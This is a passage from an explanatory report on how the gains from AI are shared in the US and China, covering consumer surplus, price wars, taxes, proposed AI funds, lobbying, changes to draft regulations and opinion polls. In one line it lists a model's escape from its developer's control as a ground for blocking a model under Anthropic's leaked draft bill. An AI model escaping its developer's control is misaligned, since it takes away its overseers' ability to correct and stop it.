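That survey is old and leaves out rural households. China publishes nothing as regular as the Fed's accounts, so the $100 billion calculation can't be repeated for Chinese families. The state's stakes are also hard to total. A fund may hold money from a city, a state bank and private investors. Two important developers, ByteDance and DeepSeek, are private companies that do not publish full accounts.

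### What users gain

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most users would pay for a product and what they do pay. A student who values a chatbot at $30 a month and pays $20 has a surplus of $10. If she switches to a free version she values at $15, her surplus rises to $15, although the company now earns nothing from her.

Nobody can observe what people would pay for a free service, so economists run choice experiments. They offer people different sums to give up AI for a month, and sometimes enforce a few of the choices so that participants take the question seriously. If most people accept $200 but few accept $10, researchers can estimate how much the service is worth to a typical user.

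Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used this method to estimate that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. The calculation is simple:

- 82 million users × $98 a month × 12 months ≈ $96 billion

The small difference is due to rounding. They estimated the main developers' U.S. revenue from these services at about $7 billion, so by this measure users received far more value than the companies collected. Stanford University's AI Index later estimated the surplus at $172 billion a year by early 2026 and found that the value to the median user had tripled in a year.

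These are the largest estimated gains for people outside the industry, but also the least certain. People usually demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a few enthusiasts can raise the average a lot. The question is also about losing AI entirely, so the answers can't be credited to any one company. The estimates leave out losses such as a lost job. Someone whose employer has replaced her with a chatbot might still value using one at home.

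There seems to be no comparable national estimate for China. Chinese users have excellent free chatbots, so their surplus could be very large. But multiplying the American figure by China's population would ignore differences in income, use and the topics users can discuss with the models.

### Falling prices and Chinese open models

The price of using AI models of a given ability has fallen fast. The AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. A company's total bill can still rise if it chooses a better model or uses many more tokens. An agent that works for hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question.

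Anthropic's accounts contain a rare direct measure of what lower prices cost a developer. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its customers kept that money, which equals about 3.5% of quarterly revenue. Many of these customers are businesses, and the accounts can't show whether they passed the savings on to their own customers or kept them as profit.

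Chinese developers have put more pressure on prices. CGTN reported in January that Zhipu's coding tool cost as little as 20 yuan (less than $3) a month, roughly a seventh of Anthropic's price. Chinese companies have also used giveaways to attract users. Before the Lunar New Year in February 2026, Alibaba promised 3 billion yuan in giveaways for its Qwen app, and Tencent promised 1 billion yuan for Yuanbao.

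Open-weight models also push prices down because any cloud company can run them, so a company that charges much more than its computing costs would lose customers to a competitor. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that open models cost about 87% less to use than closed ones and typically reached around 90% of their performance, but closed models still accounted for about 80% of use. They estimated that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models where those were good enough.

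That estimate assumes that the benchmarks measure what customers need, which they may not. A bank might pay more for reliability, technical support or a supplier it can sue. Few people own a computer that could run an open model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Most individuals instead benefit from open models through cheaper apps and lower prices for competing closed models.

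Much of this benefit crosses borders. An American company that downloads a Chinese model gains from research that Chinese investors, and sometimes Chinese taxpayers, paid for.

### Why a price war can hurt investors and help users

Suppose a chatbot costs $8 a month per user to run and has 100 subscribers at $20 a month. A rival forces the price down to $10, and 50 more people who value the service at between $10 and $20 a month subscribe.

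| | At $20 | At $10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Monthly profit | 100 × $12 = $1,200 | 150 × $2 = $300 | −$900 |
| Gain to existing subscribers | | 100 × $10 | +$1,000 |
| Gain to new subscribers, at $5 on average | | 50 × $5 | +$250 |

Users gain $1,250 while investors lose $900. The net gain of $350 comes from the new subscribers, who value the service at more than it costs to run. If the price fell below $8, investors would pay for part of every subscription. This is roughly what happens when a loss-making developer gives a chatbot away.

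Investors may accept the losses because they expect to raise prices once weaker rivals have gone. Zhipu, formally Knowledge Atlas, told shareholders in its 2025 results that the quality of its models had secured "core pricing power". If Zhipu is right, some of today's consumer surplus is temporary. Open weights limit this strategy because companies that have already downloaded a model can keep using it, paying only for computing. But an old model becomes less useful as better ones appear, so users also depend on somebody to keep publishing new open models.

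A price war is therefore good evidence that AI benefits people other than shareholders. It is weaker evidence that regulation works, because the companies cut prices to win customers, and neither China's filing rules nor California's safety law required them to.

### Workers' share of income

The labour share is the part of a firm's or economy's value added that is paid to workers. If AI lets companies produce more while pay does not rise, this share falls. In the US non-farm business sector, it was 53.8% of output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the official series began in 1947.

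Economists can't yet attribute the decline in workers' share of income to AI. The share was already falling in the 2000s, long before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed trade with China, weaker unions, older forms of automation and the growth of very profitable large companies. It also moves with the business cycle, because profits change faster than wages. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to show that the share fell more in industries that adopted AI, after accounting for these other causes.

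The labour share can also hide inequality among workers. Much of what Anthropic's employees receive in shares counts as pay in the national statistics when they exercise options or their awards vest. If the full $270 billion arrived in one year, it would equal about 1.7% of the roughly $16 trillion that American employees earn annually. The national labour share would rise slightly, and nearly all of the rise would go to a few thousand people.

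Workers' pay is a little over half of national income in China's official accounts. The accounts treat the earnings of farmers and the self-employed differently from the American series, so the two countries' levels aren't comparable. The detailed tables appear about two years late, so those that cover the spread of AI agents in 2026 will probably not be available until 2028.

### Tax and social insurance

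People who own no AI shares can still benefit if the government helps them with money raised by taxing those who profit from AI. Both countries tax wages more reliably than gains in share value. American investors normally owe tax on a gain only when they sell. Anthropic's seven founders sold shares worth nearly $2 billion in the offering. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, they would owe at most about $470 million. They would owe nothing on their remaining $162 billion of shares until they sold more. If they gave shares to charity or left them to their heirs, nobody would ever pay income tax on much of the gain.

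Chinese individuals generally pay no income tax on gains from shares listed on the mainland exchanges. Chinese companies pay 25% tax on profits, but those that qualify as high-technology businesses pay 15%, and they can deduct twice what they spend on research.

The replacement of workers can also reduce tax revenue. Take an American employer that replaces a single worker on $80,000 with software costing $30,000 a year, and suppose the worker finds no other job:

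- Payroll tax lost: 15.3% × $80,000 = $12,240
- Worker's federal income tax lost: about $8,800
- Increase in the employer's profit, including its saving on payroll tax: $80,000 + $6,120 − $30,000 = $56,120
- Extra corporate tax: 21% × $56,120 ≈ $11,800

The federal government would lose about $21,000 and gain about $12,000. The AI company would owe tax only on any profit it made from its $30,000 of sales. The government would fare better if the worker soon found another job or if the employer cut its prices and expanded.

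American pensions, Medicare and unemployment benefits depend largely on taxes on pay, so they lose funding when income shifts from wages to profits, just as more people may need help. China's social insurance also relies heavily on contributions from employers and workers. It pays the most to people with formal jobs, and a rural resident's pension averages a little over 200 yuan a month, compared with more than 3,000 yuan for a retired company employee. Benefits funded by general taxes can reach people whatever work they did, but a government has to decide to fund them every year. Social insurance gives people a legal right to a benefit, which is harder to take away.

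### Proposals for public funds and AI taxes

Several politicians and AI companies have proposed ways to distribute the gains more directly. The United States has enacted a small programme that gives children shares, but it has not enacted a national tax on AI or a public fund financed by AI profits.

| Proposal | Who proposed it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A tax of about 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 2025 | Not enacted |
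| A "robot tax" on large companies that automate | Senator Bernie Sanders, 2025 | Not enacted |
| A public wealth fund that gives every citizen a stake in AI growth | OpenAI, 2026 | Not enacted |
| A federal sovereign wealth fund | President Trump, 2025 | He ordered officials to draw up a plan |
| $1,000 in an American share fund for each child born from 2025 to 2028 | Congress and President Trump, 2025 | Enacted |

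Taxpayers fund the children's accounts, which are not a tax on AI. But the accounts will give millions of families who own no shares a small stake in the companies that profit from AI. Parents and relatives can add their own money, so richer children will probably end up with much larger accounts.

A tax on revenue would raise money immediately, though not very much at first. If Anthropic's sales continued at their third-quarter rate, a 3% tax would bring in about $2 billion a year, or $15 per American household. A public fund holding 5% of Anthropic's existing shares would have been worth about $64 billion on the first day of trading, or roughly $470 per household. The fund's figure is larger because the share price includes profits that investors expect for decades to come. But the public would bear the risk that those profits never arrive, and a government that owned part of an AI company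 would have a financial reason to regulate it gently. A tax on revenue, by contrast, falls even on companies that are losing money, and they may pass it on to users.

Anthropic has set up a voluntary version. It is putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the fund, staff pledges and company matches could together provide $156 billion for philanthropy. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, though according to the offering documents the promise is not legally binding. If they keep it, their gift would be one of the largest donations in history. The donors would still choose who benefits, whereas voters have some say over a public fund.

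China has no levy on AI or automation either, and the October employment guidelines did not propose one. It does have a public fund that could serve a similar purpose. The government has transferred 10% of the state's shares in many state-owned companies to the social security system. By the end of 2020, the transferred shares in companies owned by the central government were worth about 1.7 trillion yuan. The transfers do not cover private AI developers, but in 2023 an investment fund backed by the National Social Security Fund bought a stake in Zhipu, so a little of the company's rise in value may eventually help pay for Chinese pensions.

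## Lobbying, changes to draft rules and public opinion

In both countries, AI rules have mostly become easier on companies between first draft and final text. American lobbying records and company statements help explain who wanted the changes, while in China most of the debate over draft rules happens in private. Surveys suggest that Americans want AI to slow down and that Chinese people like AI much more than Americans do, although the Chinese answers are harder to trust.

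### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) summarises a long post that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in December 2026 about his part in this and later bills. He wrote that all the big companies hated SB 1047, and that he expected a veto unless at least one of them was neutral. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and called the governor.

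In August 2024 legislators accepted many of the company's requests. They dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He wrote that a law aimed at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

That reason fits badly with his signing SB 53 a year later, because SB 53 has the same compute threshold. As of May 2026, CSIS found only three models above the threshold in Epoch AI's public estimates, and around fifteen within a factor of ten below it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but legislators also removed that. Newsom may have changed his mind, or he may have cared more about the duties that SB 53 left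 out. After the veto, he also commissioned an expert report that recommended transparency and outside evaluation, of which SB 53 kept only transparency.

### How outside audits survived in Illinois

The audit requirement is the easiest change to follow, because it appeared in all four of the main state bills.

| Bill | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Annual outside audit | Same, but vetoed |
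| California SB 53 (2025) | None at first; added in July 2025 | Optional, with disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act (2025–26) | Required | Optional, with disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Required | Annual outside audit from 2028 |

CSIS attributes the change in New York to fierce opposition. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the provision disappeared after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Illinois legislators also faced strong lobbying, but the two best-known frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported SB 315, according to the Daily Herald. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Amodei claims that Anthropic played a key role.

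The opposition in Illinois came from groups such as TechNet, a coalition of technology executives. According to the Springfield Business Journal, a TechNet representative told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Legislators kept the audits but allowed time to prepare for them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the first audits are not due until January 2028 and that the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest.

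The companies also supplied some of the ideas for legislation. In 2025 Anthropic published a transparency framework as a model for legislators, and CSIS found that the bills that became law mostly resemble the leading developers' existing practices. However, all the state bills that CSIS examined require companies to protect their models from theft, a requirement missing from Anthropic's framework.

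### Lobbying budgets

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The figures below come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), and digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Trend | Source |
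|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million | Highest of the Big Tech companies | Gold |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July–September | About $7.5 million | Up 61% in a year | POGO |
| Google | January–June | About $6.5 million | Little changed | digi.no |
| Microsoft | January–June | About $5 million | Little changed | digi.no |
| Anthropic | January–June | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled | digi.no |
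| OpenAI | January–June | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled | digi.no |

These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's $3.53 million was about 0.02% of its revenue in the same six months. The growth in spending is more informative than the amount, because it came while members of Congress were proposing laws that could block a model's release. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm.

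The reports list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed but not which side they took. This matters because the companies disagree. The 2026 elections showed that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was oversimplifying when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Most of the campaign money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants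 stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei himself gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of it was spent on elections.

The published totals measure different things. In September, Campaign Legal Center (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation*. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, most of it before November. The $180 million includes donations to groups that do not disclose their donors, and money that the recipients had not yet spent. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the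 election.

More than a quarter of the $79 million went toward supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Sledge counts $21.3 million in spending for and against him, while Stan's figures add up to about $23 million, nearly two thirds of it from Public First in his support. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

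After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most Leading the Future spent on one of these races was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

The side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had results by the morning after the election, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Her later *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (2026) adds that both industries' super PACs also backed candidates who were always going to win, which lets them advertise a high success rate. Crypto companies supplied much of the $250 million, so these results don't isolate the effect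 of AI money.

Campaign Legal Center, which wants to limit such spending, argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. The midterms are evidence against the simplest version of that claim, that money buys seats. They provide less evidence about whether the spending frightens legislators. A legislator who watched one company's rivals spend millions against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and campaign finance reports would not show that decision.

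### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It would require independent evaluators to check frontier models, but it gave the government little power to act on what they found. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the steps for blocking a model:

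- The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.
- The department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend the model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of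 leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could never set stricter standards, and because the draft displaced the state frontier laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on the risks of automated AI research.

In June, Anthropic had publicly asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The draft kept the independent tests that the company wanted at the time, but few of the draft's critics would consider its other provisions rigorous.

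Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text only translated the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few offices that had asked. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a company need not circulate its ideal law, but thought this one would have been a bad compromise even as a starting point. In a December post, Amodei took responsibility for both the broad pre-emption and packaging the text like a finished bill. He also admitted he had never read it, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. Some online critics of the post instead accused him of promoting strict rules to hold back open-source competitors.

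Hashim and Mowshowitz both explain the draft by pointing to Anthropic's own experience with the government. Anthropic had to switch off its best models within days of releasing them, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, so it has an obvious interest in making officials go to court first. Other developers and their customers would also gain some protection against arbitrary orders. But this requirement would slow the government down when the danger was real, and the public would bear most of that risk.

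A Punchbowl report based on unnamed sources, relayed by Newsquawk, claimed that disagreements with Anthropic had delayed a bipartisan Senate bill. If that is right, a single developer can delay federal legislation, but one report of this kind is weak evidence.

### Two Chinese drafts and their final texts

The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI in April 2023. Scholars and companies criticised the draft openly, and many of the duties had changed by the time the CAC and six other departments published the final version in July.

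| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and in-house tools | No clear exemption | Exempt |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Companies take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Companies take effective measures to improve these |
| After illegal output | Retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Correct the problem and report it, with no fixed period for retraining |
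| Security assessment | All public services | Public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan under the measures | Penalties under existing laws |
| Core socialist values | Required | Required |

No developer could have obeyed the draft's rule on accurate output, because language models sometimes state falsehoods and nobody knows how to prevent this completely. The regulators made concessions on accuracy, deadlines and fines but kept the political requirement, which suggests that companies can bargain over the cost of complying with a rule more easily than over its political purpose.

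The final measures on AI companions are looser than the draft in some respects but stricter about minors. AI Safety in China compared the December 2025 draft with the text that the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026. The final version covers only continuous emotional interaction, whereas the draft covered all "human-like" AI. A human no longer has to take over the conversation when a user seems suicidal, though the provider must still intervene. The agencies also changed the title of a chapter on "service regulation" to begin with "service promotion". For minors, however, they replaced a single mode with several for different ages. They also banned virtual partners for minors and content that might lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour or develop extreme emotions.

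### How Chinese companies influence the rules

Chinese companies can comment on draft rules during a public consultation, which usually lasts about a month. The CAC does not publish the comments, so outsiders can compare the draft with the final rules but cannot find out who asked for a change.

Technical committees give companies earlier and more regular access. Developers helped write the 2025 safety standard that, in practice, they must now pass, and engineers who know what their models can do have many chances to argue that a threshold is too high. Not all members are companies. Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, has joined TC260's AI safety working group, so the newsletter benefits from inside knowledge but is not an independent source on that committee.

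Company leaders also meet officials directly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and one with Xi Jinping the following month. Some technology executives sit in the national legislature or its advisory body, where they submit proposals on AI. China has no public register of lobbying and no competitive elections in which companies could fund campaigns. A Chinese developer therefore depends on officials' willingness to listen. It can tell them that a requirement is unworkable, but running advertisements against them would be unwise.

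### Capture or correction

A softened rule may be a sign of regulatory capture, in which officials put the industry's interests before the public's. It may also mean that companies warned officials about a duty nobody could meet. The final text can be identical in both cases, so the best evidence is whether the duty was feasible and whether officials looked for another way to achieve its purpose.

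The removal of outside audits from the RAISE Act looks more like capture. TechNet's complaint about missing standards was reasonable, because an audit without standards could reassure the public about a dangerous model. But Illinois dealt with the same problem by waiting until 2028, and New York could have done the same. Two leading developers supported the Illinois law, and in September six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors, which suggests they expect such audits to be possible. The case for seeing the removal as a correction was stronger when New York negotiated its text, since fewer people then had experience auditing frontier models, but that was a better reason to delay the audits than to remove them.

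For China, take the rule that a human must take over when a companion app's user seems suicidal. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that the rate is the same for a Chinese companion app with 10 million weekly users, and that each case takes a member of staff half an hour:

- Cases: 10 million × 0.15% = 15,000 a week
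- Staff time: 15,000 × 0.5 = 7,500 hours a week
- Full-time staff: 7,500 / 40 ≈ 190

False alarms would raise the number, and companion apps may attract more people in distress. Even so, a company the size of ByteDance or Tencent could afford several hundred trained staff. An app with 10,000 users would have only about 15 cases a week, but they could come at any hour. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five full-time staff, and a company that small might not have any other employees.

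The rule was therefore expensive for large companies and nearly impossible for small ones to follow. If feasibility had been the only concern, the agencies could have kept it for the largest services. Dropping it for everyone saved money for companies that could have complied, as would be expected if the industry had captured its regulators. But the ban on virtual partners for minors is evidence against capture, and officials who already wanted a companion industry may have needed little persuading.

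### What people tell pollsters

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. AP-NORC recruits its survey panel by randomly selecting home addresses, so people cannot volunteer for it. Its polls usually have a little over 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is far too small to change the result.

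The question was about speed, and people can be happy using AI but still want it to slow down. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked more generally whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited or more concerned. Of the 5,023 respondents, half were more concerned, 10% were more excited, and most of the rest felt both equally.

Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* covered 32 countries and found more excitement in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Ipsos has normally asked people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them excited, and separately whether they agree that these make them nervous, so the same person can agree with both. The 2024 edition asked Chinese and American respondents whether such products have more benefits than drawbacks. The public relations company Edelman asked about trust in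 a five-country poll in late 2025.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 2026 | Randomly recruited panel | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or neither? | 64% too fast | Not surveyed |
| Pew, 2025 | Randomly recruited panel | More excited or more concerned? | 50% more concerned | Not surveyed |
| Ipsos, 2024 | Online panels, about 1,000 in each country | More benefits than drawbacks? | 39% yes | 83% yes |
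| Edelman, 2025 | Online panels, about 1,000 in each country | Do you trust AI? | 32% yes | 87% yes |

Good Chinese data on jobs are much scarcer. Recruitment sites survey their own users, many of whom are looking for work and so are more anxious than average. Interviews with displaced and worried workers in the Chinese press show that some people fear losing work to AI, but not how common this fear is. High trust in AI does not rule out the fear, since a translator may trust a translation tool because it is good enough to replace her.

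### Who answers, and how freely

Online panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys. Ipsos itself warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Suppose that 90% of connected city residents like AI but only 60% of everyone else does, and that the first group makes up 40% of the population but 80% of the panel:

- Panel result: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%
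- True figure: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%

Pollsters can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but this fails if the few villagers on an online panel are keener on technology than other villagers. Weighting also cannot recover the views of people who are not online at all, who made up about a fifth of China's population in 2025.

Chinese respondents may also be afraid to criticise something their government promotes. Researchers can estimate this effect with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements they agree with but not which ones. One group gets three harmless statements, and another gets the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government's AI policy". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.5, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If 92% agreed when asked directly, roughly 22% were hiding their opinion.

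Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four list experiments in an online survey in China and found support for the government 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower than under direct questioning. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that support for the Party was over 90% under direct questioning but between 50% and 70% in list experiments. Researchers disagree about the cause. Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang (2018), in *Who Is Afraid of the Chinese State?*, doubted that fear explains why people overstate their trust in the government. List experiments are also imprecise, and some respondents miscount or rush.

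None of these experiments asked about AI, which is a much safer subject than the Party. Subtracting both the 25 points for self-censorship and the 12 points from the panel example, as a crude upper limit on the correction, would reduce Ipsos's 83% to 46%, still above the American 39%. Chinese people probably like AI more than Americans do, but by less than the published gap.

### Whether policy follows opinion

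American policy has followed opinion most closely where people could vote on a specific question. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win Congress. State legislators have also acted, as the nearly unanimous vote in Illinois shows. Congress has not, although majorities of both parties' supporters think AI is moving too fast.

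*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy questions and found that rich Americans and business groups had considerable independent influence on federal policy, while average citizens had almost none. Critics replied that rich and average Americans want the same thing on most questions, so average citizens often get their way anyway. AI may soon provide a better test, because the companies disagree among themselves and the newly elected Congress will know how the super PACs' candidates did.

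Chinese leaders do not need to win elections, but they watch for discontent. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu sent requests for help to 2,103 county governments. About a third replied to an ordinary request, and a hint that the writer might organise a protest raised the rate by 8 to 10 percentage points. This suggests officials respond to opinion mainly when it could turn into collective action. The October 2026 employment guidelines fit that pattern, since they followed months of public worry about jobs and tell officials to prepare for mass unemployment. However, a government that wanted only to protect its tax revenue could also have had reason to issue them.

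Even a government that followed public opinion perfectly might not make people better off. A Chinese office worker may trust AI because her chatbot is free and news coverage of AI is favourable, and then lose her job to AI. An American who votes against a local data centre may still pay less for software because one was built elsewhere.
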